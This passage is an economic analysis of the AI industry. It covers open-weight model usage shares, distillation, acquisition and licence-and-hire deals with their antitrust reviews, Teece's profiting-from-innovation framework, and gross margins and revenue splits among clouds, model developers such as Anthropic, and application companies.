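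Chinese models dominate some usage figures and barely appear in others. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and US developers' models for 33%. Tully and colleagues estimated that Chinese open-weight models had 1% of enterprise use in late 2025, and that the share held by all open models had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. Growth between the two dates probably explains some of the difference, but most of it must come from who was using the models and what was counted.

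OpenRouter's figures aren't market shares, because most large customers don't go through it. A company that buys Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon doesn't appear in them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) rejects OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited range of users and models, and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Share of usage also differs from share of revenue. If Chinese models processed 66 million tokens at 50 cents per million and American ones processed 33 million at $5 per million, the Chinese models would have two thirds of the tokens but only 17% of the revenue.

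Longpre and colleagues counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found a much closer contest. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers' models had 17.1% of downloads and American developers' models had 15.8%. More than half of the downloads went to versions posted by unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of whom adapt or repackage other developers' models. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since a model downloaded once may handle millions of requests or none.

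Open-weight competition also depends on a company being willing to pay for training and give away the model. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to do this with Llama because it makes its money from advertising, and that it had little choice because its first Llama model was too weak to sell. After Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta released no major new version for the rest of the year, which Tully and colleagues think contributed to the decline in enterprises' use of open models. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but it becomes outdated within a year or so, and open models then keep pressure on prices only if another developer releases a better one.

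### Distillation and the length of a lead

Even a developer that keeps its weights secret has to let customers see its model's answers, and a rival can learn from those. In distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of tasks, collects the answers, discards the bad ones if it can check them, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the cost of finding out how to get good answers. Vipra and Korinek mention an early case from 2023, when researchers trained the open model Alpaca on a closed model's outputs.

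Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Fried reports that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service, and that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation. With revenue of about $33 billion over those months, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Because customers can break the terms in other ways, this range is an upper limit on the distillation Anthropic identified, and it excludes any the company missed.

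Anthropic earns money from these customers in the short run, but they may be shortening its lead. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a new model and earns $300 million a month above running costs until rivals catch up. A 12-month lead brings in $3.6 billion, which is $1.6 billion more than the model cost. If distillation cuts the lead to five months, the model brings in $1.5 billion and the developer loses $500 million.

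Distillation therefore helps customers up to a point, because it keeps any developer from charging high prices for long. Past that point, developers have less reason to pay for research, or more reason to restrict who can use their best models. A rival also can't easily use distillation to surpass the model it copies, so a company that relies on it will probably remain somewhat behind. As a result, distillation limits the price of older capabilities more than the price of the newest ones.

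### Research outside the leading developers

Only a few companies train frontier models, mainly because of the cost. But people also use "AI research" to mean several other kinds of work, most of which happen in many places.

Far more people adapt existing models than train new ones. They may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that groups doing this had become an important layer between the original developers and the users. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads. By 2025, developers outside the top 20 accounted for more than half. Commercial products use adapted models too. Tully and colleagues report that Cursor based an internal model on Qwen. An application company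 can therefore do some of its own model research without paying for pretraining.

According to Tully and colleagues, writing better instructions is still the most common way to customise a model, followed by giving it relevant documents, and only the most advanced teams fine-tune. Wang and colleagues found that large enterprises had moved away from fine-tuning, although startups often used fine-tuned open models. Companies that don't fine-tune seem to be choosing not to, more than being unable to, because general models improve every few months and can overtake a model fine-tuned the year before.

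Universities can develop new training methods, study small models and test how open-weight ones behave. They generally can't repeat a frontier training run, so they can't easily check a developer's claims about one. Marciniak considers this the main harm of the divide, because independent researchers need enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on the companies for it. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, and a university often can't afford to run the larger test. A developer that can afford it may then get most of the commercial benefit from an idea that began elsewhere.

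The open models people download have also become less transparent. Models whose developers disclosed their training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. An outsider who has only a model's weights can run it, alter it and look for faults, but can't retrain it from scratch or trace a fault to the data that caused it.

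## Acquisitions, hiring deals and cloud investments

A company that is short of researchers, customers or computing power can sometimes get them by buying all or part of another company, so its deals are evidence of what it finds scarce. Such deals can also concentrate the industry, because a startup that trains its own models is no longer much of a rival to Google once Google has hired its founders.

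### Four kinds of deal

In a full acquisition, the buyer gets control of the whole company, including its code, contracts, customers, debts and lawsuits. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, bought Fin, the maker of a customer-service agent, this way. US law requires companies to notify the government of most acquisitions above a threshold ($126.4 million in 2025, adjusted every year) and then wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Many other countries base their thresholds on sales, so they can miss a startup with excellent researchers and hardly any customers. Review doesn't always take long. Salesforce (2026) announced the Fin deal in June and expected it to close between November and January, but it closed on 10 September (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*).

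In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer hires a startup's founders and some of its staff, and pays the startup for a licence to use its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others. The startup's shareholders receive much of the money and still own the company, which keeps its name, its customers and the employees the buyer didn't hire. Because no shares change hands, the buyer normally doesn't have to notify anyone. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that a licence followed by some hiring looks on paper like two normal business decisions.

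The buyer in a hiring deal has little control, since the people it hires can leave. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who had helped invent the design behind modern language models. OpenAI hired Shazeer away in June 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. Google still has the licence it got in the deal, but the deal's best-known researcher stayed less than two years.

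A minority stake gives the buyer a share of future profits and sometimes a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or access to private information. Whether it triggers government review depends mostly on the buyer's voting rights and influence. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data for training models. It took non-voting shares, which US companies can generally buy without notifying the government. As part of the deal, Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Britain's rules are broader and cover any stake that gives the buyer "material influence" over the company's policy, even one well short of control.

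A cloud investment is a minority stake in a developer that also agrees to buy computing from the investor. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Authorities treat the stake like any other minority stake. The cloud company doesn't control the developer, but it gains a large customer. Leaving will become harder for the developer as it adapts more of its software to the cloud company's machines.

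The purchases can also make the stake cheaper. If a cloud company invests $4 billion, and the developer spends $3 billion of it on computing that costs the cloud company $2 billion to provide, the cloud company's net cost is $3 billion for shares that would have cost another investor $4 billion. This saving is real only if the developer would otherwise have bought its computing elsewhere, because the cloud company would have earned the $1 billion profit on any purchases the developer was going to make from it anyway.

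### Fourteen deals

The table lists deals by announcement date. Several prices come from press reports because buyers often don't disclose what they pay for a licence.

| Announced | Buyer and its layer | Target | Price | What the buyer got | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft (cloud and applications) | Inflection AI | about $650m | Licence, two founders, most of the staff | Done; Inflection turned to software for businesses |
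| August 2024 | Google (all four layers) | Character.AI | about $2.7bn | Licence, two founders, some researchers | Done; Shazeer now at OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Amazon (cloud) | Anthropic | $4bn | Minority stake, and a large customer for its chips | Done; Anthropic remains independent |
| June 2025 | Meta (models and applications) | Scale AI | $14.3bn | 49% non-voting stake, chief executive, some staff | Done; Scale still operates |
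| July 2025 | Google (all four layers) | Windsurf | $2.4bn | Licence, chief executive, some researchers | Done |
| July 2025 | Cognition (applications) | Rest of Windsurf | not announced | Product, brand, customers, remaining staff | Done |
| December 2025 | Nvidia (chips) | Groq | $17bn to $20bn | Licence to chip technology, founder, other executives | Done; US Justice Department investigating |
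| December 2025 | Meta (models and applications) | Manus | about $2bn | AI agent, its users, its team | Undone on China's orders; independent again |
| May 2026 | OpenAI (models and applications) | Tomoro | not announced | About 150 deployment staff | Engineers reportedly in place by July |
| June 2026 | OpenAI (models and applications) | Ona | not announced | Technology for long-running coding agents | Agreed, subject to approval |
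| June 2026 | Salesforce (applications) | Fin | $3.6bn | Product, customers, AI team, its own model | Closed 10 September 2026 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX (models and computing) | Anysphere, maker of Cursor | $60bn in shares | Coding product, users, data, AI team | Closed 14 August 2026 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI (models and applications) | Northslope | not announced | Hundreds of deployment engineers | Agreed, subject to approval |
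| November 2026 | OpenAI (models and applications) | Pierre | not announced | Tools for programmers, a small team | Agreed, subject to approval |

On 16 June, days after its IPO, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The merger took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). SpaceX had merged with xAI earlier in the year, so it also trains the Grok models. It paid for Anysphere entirely in shares, so the $60 billion price depends on how investors value SpaceX.

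Reported prices for the Groq deal differ. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gives $17 billion, while DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) gives about $20 billion.

The Tomoro and Northslope deals are part of OpenAI's new deployment business. OpenAI (2026) said that Tomoro would bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, and by July Zhao Ying of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn was counting them among the unit's staff. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet received regulatory clearance for the Northslope deal when it confirmed it.

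### What the buyers were short of

Of the thirteen deals other than Amazon's investment in Anthropic, five were mainly for research staff or technology (Inflection, Character.AI, Scale AI, Google's part of Windsurf, and Groq). Six were mainly for customers, products or deployment staff (the rest of Windsurf, Manus, Tomoro, Fin, Cursor and Northslope).

Ona and Pierre are harder to classify because both deals were for product engineering. *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex* (Hale, 2026) describes Ona as providing an environment in which OpenAI's coding agent can work on long tasks. Pierre makes software for browsing files and reviewing code changes. The totals are seven deals for research and technology and six for customers, products and deployment staff if both count as technology, or five and eight if both count as products.

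The comparison is even less stable by price, because one deal determines which group is larger. The five research deals cost between $37 billion and $40 billion. The deals for products and customers cost at least $65.6 billion, counting only those with known prices, but Cursor accounts for $60 billion of that, leaving $5.6 billion for the rest.

Cursor may not belong with the products, either. Kanchwala's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor In $60 Billion All-Stock Deal* mentions both Cursor's growing user base and its data on how developers work, which could help SpaceX train better coding models. Cursor (2026) says the deal grew out of an April partnership to speed up its own model training, and presents Grok 4.6, released two days before the merger took effect, as an early result of working together. If Cursor counts as a research deal, research spending comes to almost $100 billion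 and spending on products and customers to less than $6 billion.

The Windsurf deals are more informative than the totals because two buyers divided one company within days. OpenAI had agreed to pay about $3 billion for all of Windsurf, which made a coding tool, but the offer lapsed on 11 July 2025. The same day, Google announced that it was hiring the chief executive, a co-founder and some of the research staff, and it paid $2.4 billion for them and a licence. Three days later Cognition, which made a rival coding agent, agreed to buy the rest, including the product, the brand, more than 350 business customers, annual revenue of about $82 million and most of the employees.

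If all of Windsurf was worth $3 billion, Google's payment left about $600 million for everything Cognition bought. By that estimate, the researchers and the licence were worth four times as much as the business. The estimate is rough because the business was probably worth less without its founders, and a company that has just lost its leaders is in a weak position to negotiate a good price. OpenAI and Google may also have valued the same researchers differently. Still, Google could have tried to buy the whole company and chose not to take the customers, though it already had many customers and a strong reason to avoid merger review.

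The Fin and Cursor deals can each support both sides of the dispute, because each company had something the other lacked. Fin's co-founder, Eoghan McCabe, said that Salesforce could spread the product much faster than Fin could alone. Salesforce already had a large sales force. The deal gave it an AI team and a model trained for customer service, and it put Fin inside its AI Labs. The sale therefore suggests that go-to-market execution was scarce for Fin and technology for Salesforce. Similarly, developers used Cursor every day, but the company needed more chips, which SpaceX had. Economists call a sales force or a supply of chips a complementary asset, because an innovation needs it to earn money.

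Even when a target has customers, the buyer may be paying for something else. Dina reports that Salesforce also held talks to buy Listen Labs, which automates customer research, for around $2 billion, or 67 times its revenue. That implies revenue of about $30 million a year, so most of the price would have been for growth, technology or staff. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding app already used two of Pierre's open-source tools, which will remain open source. OpenAI could have kept using them for free, so it was presumably paying for the people who write them and for Pierre's code-storage service.

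All five research deals date from 2024 and 2025, while all six deals from 2026 bought products, tools, customers or deployment staff. This fits the idea that models can do more than customers use them for, and that customers now need help with deployment. But OpenAI made four of the six 2026 deals, and two of those four followed directly from its decision in May to set up a business with more than $4 billion to expand and buy firms like Tomoro. Developers also still wanted researchers in 2026. OpenAI hired Shazeer that year, but the table of deals doesn't include ordinary hires.

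That omission is one reason a hand-picked list can't prove which input is scarce. A developer can recruit researchers or salespeople one at a time, and probably buys a company only when it wants a whole team quickly or something it can't recruit. The table also over-represents large, controversial or recent deals and leaves out hundreds of small ones. Replacing three of the listed deals could reverse the count. A fairer test would classify all AI deals above a certain price over several years, using a rule written in advance, and compare them with ordinary hiring. Even then, the result would show what buyers wanted more of, given what they already had, and not what limits the industry.

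### Do these deals entrench an oligopoly?

Critics argue that such deals keep a few large companies dominant. A new developer threatens the companies best able to supply the money and chips it needs, and those companies can offer its founders more than they could expect to earn by competing. When an incumbent gains a team this way, customers lose a possible alternative.

The most extreme version is the killer acquisition. *Killer Acquisitions* (Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, 2021) defines this as an incumbent buying an innovative company solely to discontinue its projects and pre-empt future competition. The researchers studied drug companies, where public records show whether work on a drug continues after a takeover. Drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's existing products were about 23% less likely to continue than other acquired projects. The researchers estimated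 that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. These deals clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the US government.

An incumbent can profit from buying a startup even if it plans to scrap the startup's product. Suppose the incumbent expects to earn $10 billion from a market it has to itself. If the startup enters, competition will cut that to $6 billion, and the startup will earn $3 billion. The incumbent would pay up to $4 billion to prevent this, and the startup's owners would accept anything above $3 billion. Both gain from a sale at $3.5 billion, but customers lose the lower prices that competition would have brought.

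The motive for a killer acquisition is much weaker with four equal incumbents than with one. If a startup's entry would cost them $4 billion in total, each would lose $1 billion, and none would pay $3 billion alone to prevent that. By this reasoning, killer acquisitions are less of a worry among model developers, where several companies compete closely, than in AI chips, where Nvidia is far ahead.

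None of the fourteen deals clearly fits the definition. Cursor, Fin, Windsurf and Manus all kept their products going after their sales. Inflection and Character.AI come closer, because both largely stopped training their own foundation models after their founders left. But Microsoft and Google put the people they hired to work on similar research, so they didn't hire them solely to stop their work. Both startups were also struggling to pay for larger training runs and might have stopped anyway. The deals could still reduce competition about as much as closing the startups would have, since customers have two fewer independent developers to choose from.

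Groq is the most worrying case because it designs chips for inference, the part of Nvidia's market where specialised rivals seemed to have the best chance. Nvidia points out that its licence is non-exclusive and that Groq still exists, but Stanciuc observes that Groq could still have lost its ability to compete as it did before. Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* names the founder, Jonathan Ross, and Sunny Madra, another executive, among those who went to Nvidia. A chip design is hard to improve without the people who understand it best, so Groq may no longer be a competitor even though it kept its design.

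A stake can also harm the buyer's rivals without removing a competitor. Scale AI had supplied data to several developers, including OpenAI and Google, and both cut back their work with it after Meta bought its stake. They had good reason, because a data supplier learns a lot about what its customers are trying to teach their models. Meta's rivals lost a supplier they could trust without Meta having to close Scale or refuse anyone service.

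### The prospect of a sale as a reason to enter

Defenders of these deals reply that many startups exist only because someone might buy them. Suppose a startup needs $100 million from investors. It has a 5% chance of succeeding independently and being worth $1 billion, and a 20% chance of being bought by a larger company for $400 million. Those chances are worth $50 million and $80 million, so the expected value is $130 million and investors fund it. If the government banned all such purchases, the expected value would fall to $50 million and investors would not fund the company. Customers would lose the 5% chance of a new independent competitor.

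But authorities rarely propose to ban every sale. If they stop only the dominant company from buying, the price falls to whatever the next bidder will pay. The startup is still worth $120 million to its investors if that price is $350 million, but only $90 million, less than it costs to start, if the price is $200 million. The argument about entry therefore depends on how close the second-best offer is to the best one. In AI the second-best offer often seems good, since Google, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX, Nvidia and others all want similar teams. When OpenAI's offer for Windsurf lapsed, Google and Cognition both made deals within three days.

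The prospect of a sale also affects which companies people start. Investors who hope to sell to a large developer have more reason to fund a tool the developer lacks than a direct rival that would need billions of dollars. Pierre's tools were already in OpenAI's product when OpenAI bought the company. These startups may be useful to customers, but they won't do much to reduce concentration among the developers.

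Licence-and-hire deals also weaken the defence because the reward may not reach everyone who took the risk. People accept lower pay at a startup partly because they hope their shares will be valuable if someone buys it. Google hired only some of Windsurf's staff, and many of the others expected to get little or nothing until Cognition promised that every employee would share in its own deal. If engineers come to expect founders to leave without them, startups will have to pay more to hire them, and some companies that depend on the prospect of a sale won't get started.

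On balance, the case for entering the market is strong for application companies and weaker for companies that threaten a dominant supplier. Many acquirers compete for a good coding tool, and starting a new one costs comparatively little. Few companies could replace Groq, and Nvidia had more to gain than anyone else from owning or weakening it.

### What governments have done

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over documents about the partnerships. Its staff found that the cloud companies had gained large stakes or rights to a share of revenue. They had also gained various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, or to limit what the developers did with the cloud companies'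 competitors. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and the cloud companies received confidential technical and business information.

The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make it harder for the partnered developers to change clouds, and give the cloud companies information that no other competitor could get. The study did not conclude that any partnership broke the law. Changing clouds now looks like less of a problem for Anthropic, which can make its several cloud suppliers compete for its business, though its long-term commitments limit how much it could move.

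US authorities have since looked hardest at licence-and-hire deals. In May 2025 the press reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's arrangement with Character.AI. The department opened its inquiry into Nvidia and Groq shortly after they announced their deal that December, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Stanciuc. The department wants to know whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review. Investigators could seek fines but probably won't try to undo the deal. The test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Investigators would therefore have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though it wasn't structured as one.

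Britain had already accepted an argument of that kind. In September 2024 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because Microsoft had taken over a team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. But in late 2024 the CMA decided that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation, and in March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had held influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to acquire control.

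Before the FTC's study, seven EU member states asked the European Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, although the deal fell below their own thresholds for merger review. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in a different case, about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission couldn't accept such requests from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter. Some countries can review small deals under national law, so they can still make such requests. Italy did so for Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out work among chips, and the Commission cleared the deal in December 2024.

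China took the strongest action, for reasons that had little to do with competition. In 2026 its main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, which makes an agent that browses the web and writes reports. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company from China to Singapore in 2025, closing their Chinese offices and laying off staff, and Meta bought it that December. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) links the order to China's efforts to keep US companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) gives national security as the official reason.

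Separating Manus from Meta took months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion, about half of what Meta had paid, to buy the company back. In August, Manus told some users to save their files because it was about to delete everything they had created since Meta bought it. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the founders were back in charge by September, but it was still unclear who would own the company. The Chinese technology company Tencent might become its largest shareholder.

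## How revenue is divided between clouds, model developers and applications

A company can create a lot of value and keep very little of it. Value creation is the benefit a product brings to everyone involved, minus the cost of providing it, and value capture is the part of that benefit one company keeps. The dispute over whether research or go-to-market execution is the bottleneck is mostly about creation, but founders and investors also care about capture, because the company that removes a bottleneck is not always the one that profits from it.

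Suppose an insurer pays $100 a month for an assistant that saves $1,000 of a claims handler's time, leaving the insurer $900 better off. The application company pays $75 of that $100 to a model developer for inference and keeps $25, out of which it has to pay its engineers and salespeople. The developer pays about $11 for the computing, which cloud and chip companies share, and keeps about $64, out of which it has to pay for research. Spending 75% of revenue on inference is common among fast-growing AI applications, and the developer's ratio of computing costs to revenue matches Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

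If a rival offers an equally good assistant for $80, the application company has to match the price and keeps only $5. The assistant still saves $1,000, so it creates as much value as before, but the insurer keeps $20 more of it.

### Teece's account of who profits

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece tried to explain why inventors of successful products often earn less from them than imitators or suppliers do. He started with how easily others can copy the product. Copying is hard if a patent holds up in court, or if the technology depends on know-how that nobody has written down. An innovator with that kind of protection can take its time and license the invention without losing control of it.

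If an innovation is easy to copy, who profits from it depends on who owns the complementary assets, such as factories, sales forces and service networks. Some of these are generic, like delivery vans, which anyone can hire, so their owners can't demand a share of the profit. Others are specialised and available from few suppliers, so an owner can charge the innovator a high price, or copy the product and keep all the profit. Sometimes the specialised asset is also worth little without the innovation, and then neither side can demand too much from the other.

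While companies are still trying out different designs, the best design can win customers. Once the industry settles on one, companies compete mainly on price and distribution, where the owners of complementary assets are strongest.

Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner. EMI, a British music and electronics company, introduced it in the early 1970s, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, later shared a Nobel Prize. But hospitals needed training and reliable servicing, and EMI had little experience selling medical equipment. General Electric already had salespeople and service engineers in American hospitals. EMI lost its lead within six years of entering the American market and left the business soon afterwards.

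Model developers are more exposed to imitation than a drug company with a patent. They keep their best models' weights secret, but distillation, departing staff and published research let rivals catch up within months. Complementary assets should therefore matter a great deal, and the scarcest is computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies, while Google owns its chips, data centres and models, as well as products with billions of users. On Teece's account, Google should keep more of each dollar of revenue than a developer that rents, at least while computing power is scarce. But cloud companies also depend on developers to some extent, because a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on chips needs customers large enough to use them.

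Application companies have even less protection from competitors. A rival can try the product, buy the same model and build similar software around it, but it can't easily copy a connection to an insurer's records or the trust of a claims department that has used the product for two years. However, the insurer owns the records, and an established software company may already have the sales force to sell to it.

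*有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* ("They have users and revenue, but AI apps are not a good business"; 祝, 2026) describes a Chinese tool that generated academic papers and had none of these assets. In 2023 each paper cost 0.1 or 0.2 yuan to generate and sold for about 70 yuan. Revenue that year was about 10 million yuan, half of it profit. By 2025 the general chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek could write long texts for less or for nothing, and the tool's revenue fell to zero, though students presumably still got their papers written.

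### The gross margin on a $100 subscription

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Traditional software companies have high gross margins because serving another customer costs them almost nothing. Companies that sell AI applications pay for inference on every request, as GitHub found with its fixed-price Copilot plans.

| | Monthly inference cost | Gross margin |
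|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $75 | 25% |
| Token prices fall 30% and usage doubles | $105 | −5% |
| Half of that usage then moves to a model at one fifth of the price | $63 | 37% |

In the second row, the lower price alone would have cut the bill from $75 to $52.50, but twice the usage brings it to $105. The company now loses $5 a month on a customer who likes the product more than before. With prices down 30%, usage can rise by 43% before the margin drops below its original 25%, and by 90% before the margin reaches zero.

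In the third row, half of the $105 of usage stays on the expensive model and costs $52.50. The other half moves to a cheap model and costs a fifth as much, $10.50. The company would need to move only about 36% of its usage to get back to a 25% margin. But cheap models make more mistakes. If one in ten requests to the cheap model fails and the company has to rerun it on the expensive one, the total cost rises from $63 to about $68 and the margin falls to 32%. That is still much better than −5%, provided the company can detect the failures before its customers do.

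The first developer's revenue from this customer rose from $75 to $105 as usage grew, then halved to $52.50 when work moved to the cheap model. The cheap model's supplier gets $10.50, and the application company keeps the rest of the saving unless competition makes it cut its price.

According to 祝, the investment firm Bessemer found an average gross margin close to the 25% starting point among fast-growing AI companies. Mature cloud software companies usually have about 70%. Bessemer's own presentation, *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), separates "supernovas", which averaged $40 million of annual recurring revenue in their first year and $125 million in their second, from "shooting stars", which began at $3 million and took four years to pass $100 million. Next Big Teng's *The State of AI 2025* puts the shooting stars' gross margin at about 60%. The data come largely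 from companies Bessemer knows as an investor and are more than a year old, but the contrast suggests that low margins result partly from growing fast and are not an unavoidable result of using someone else's model.

Free users account for some of the losses at application companies. Kuse, an AI workspace product, was gaining more than 10,000 users a day in early 2026 and gave each of them trial credit worth several dollars. Its founder slowed growth to stop the losses, and repeated price changes have only just made its gross margin positive.

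Companies also differ in where they record the cost of free users, so published margins can mislead. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a gross margin of about 60% for 2024, but it had counted roughly $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. Including those costs would have made the margin negative. Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter to January 2026, or about −31% with free users' inference included. Five months later SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for the company that makes Cursor, so investors expected it to capture much more value later.

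### Where Anthropic's revenue goes

Anthropic has published far more about its finances than other independent developers, and much of this section therefore describes that one company. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and, according to Kahn, a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, which makes its gross margin about 85%. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

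A margin of 85% is higher than mature cloud software companies usually achieve, but it excludes the cost of training models. Dina (2026) made the same point about an earlier estimate of 80% in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*. Accountants treat training as research, but Anthropic's research is closer to a running cost because the company needs new models just to keep its customers. Subtracting its research spending as well leaves about 25% of revenue. This happens to be close to the gross margin of a fast-growing application company, which still has to pay for its own research out of that margin.

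Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in earlier press reports. The table combines figures from the prospectus with the company's figures for computing.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
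|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72 cents | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48 cents | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58 cents | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that in the last quarter of 2025 the company earned only 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. It made a loss in the third quarter only because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

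Over the nine months, suppliers of computing received about 57 cents of every dollar that Anthropic took in. Most of this went on research, so it bought future models as well as the answers customers had paid for. The 57 cents also excludes what cloud companies earn as shops. Fried reports that nearly half of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which charge a platform fee on top of what they earn from computing. If the average fee were 20%, it would have come to about $1.6 billion, and counting it as a cost of serving customers would have lowered the gross margin from 85% to about 75%. (The 20% is only an illustration.)

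Anthropic's revenue is hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two companies account for sales through cloud partners differently. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, including the partner's share, while OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20% of the sale. A $100 sale would therefore add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but $20 to OpenAI's, even if both companies kept the same amount.

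Cloud companies can profit a third time, as shareholders. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026. At the time, investors valued the whole company at $380 billion, about a quarter of its value at its stock-market listing in November. Such shareholders can gain without much say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally carries no votes.

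Anthropic's customers are less concentrated than its suppliers. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of the year, and none provided more than 10%, according to Sacra. The top five's share was 21% in the third quarter, down from about 29% in the first half if the same five were largest throughout.

The biggest imbalance is between what Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers and what its customers have promised to pay it. By November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and some stretching over two decades. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. As of June, its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business. Of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined, 70% by value was non-cancellable, so Anthropic's shareholders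 would bear most of the loss if demand fell short. One exception is a contract with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also trains a rival model and owns Cursor, so Anthropic is renting a complementary asset from a competitor, a position Teece warned innovators about.

### Profits at each layer

Chip and cloud companies were making much larger operating profits than model developers. The chip and cloud figures here are mostly a year older than Anthropic's, and all three of those chip and cloud companies also have business outside AI.

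| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0bn | 63% |
| Amazon Web Services | Third quarter of 2025 | $33.0bn | 35% |
| Google Cloud | Third quarter of 2025 | $15.2bn | 24% |
| Anthropic | First nine months of 2026 | $33.2bn | −4% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1bn | −160% |

Google Cloud's sales were about $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Much of what a cloud company collects goes to chip makers, since chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. A model developer's spending can be concentrated on one cloud company. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which used accounts that OpenAI did not publish itself.

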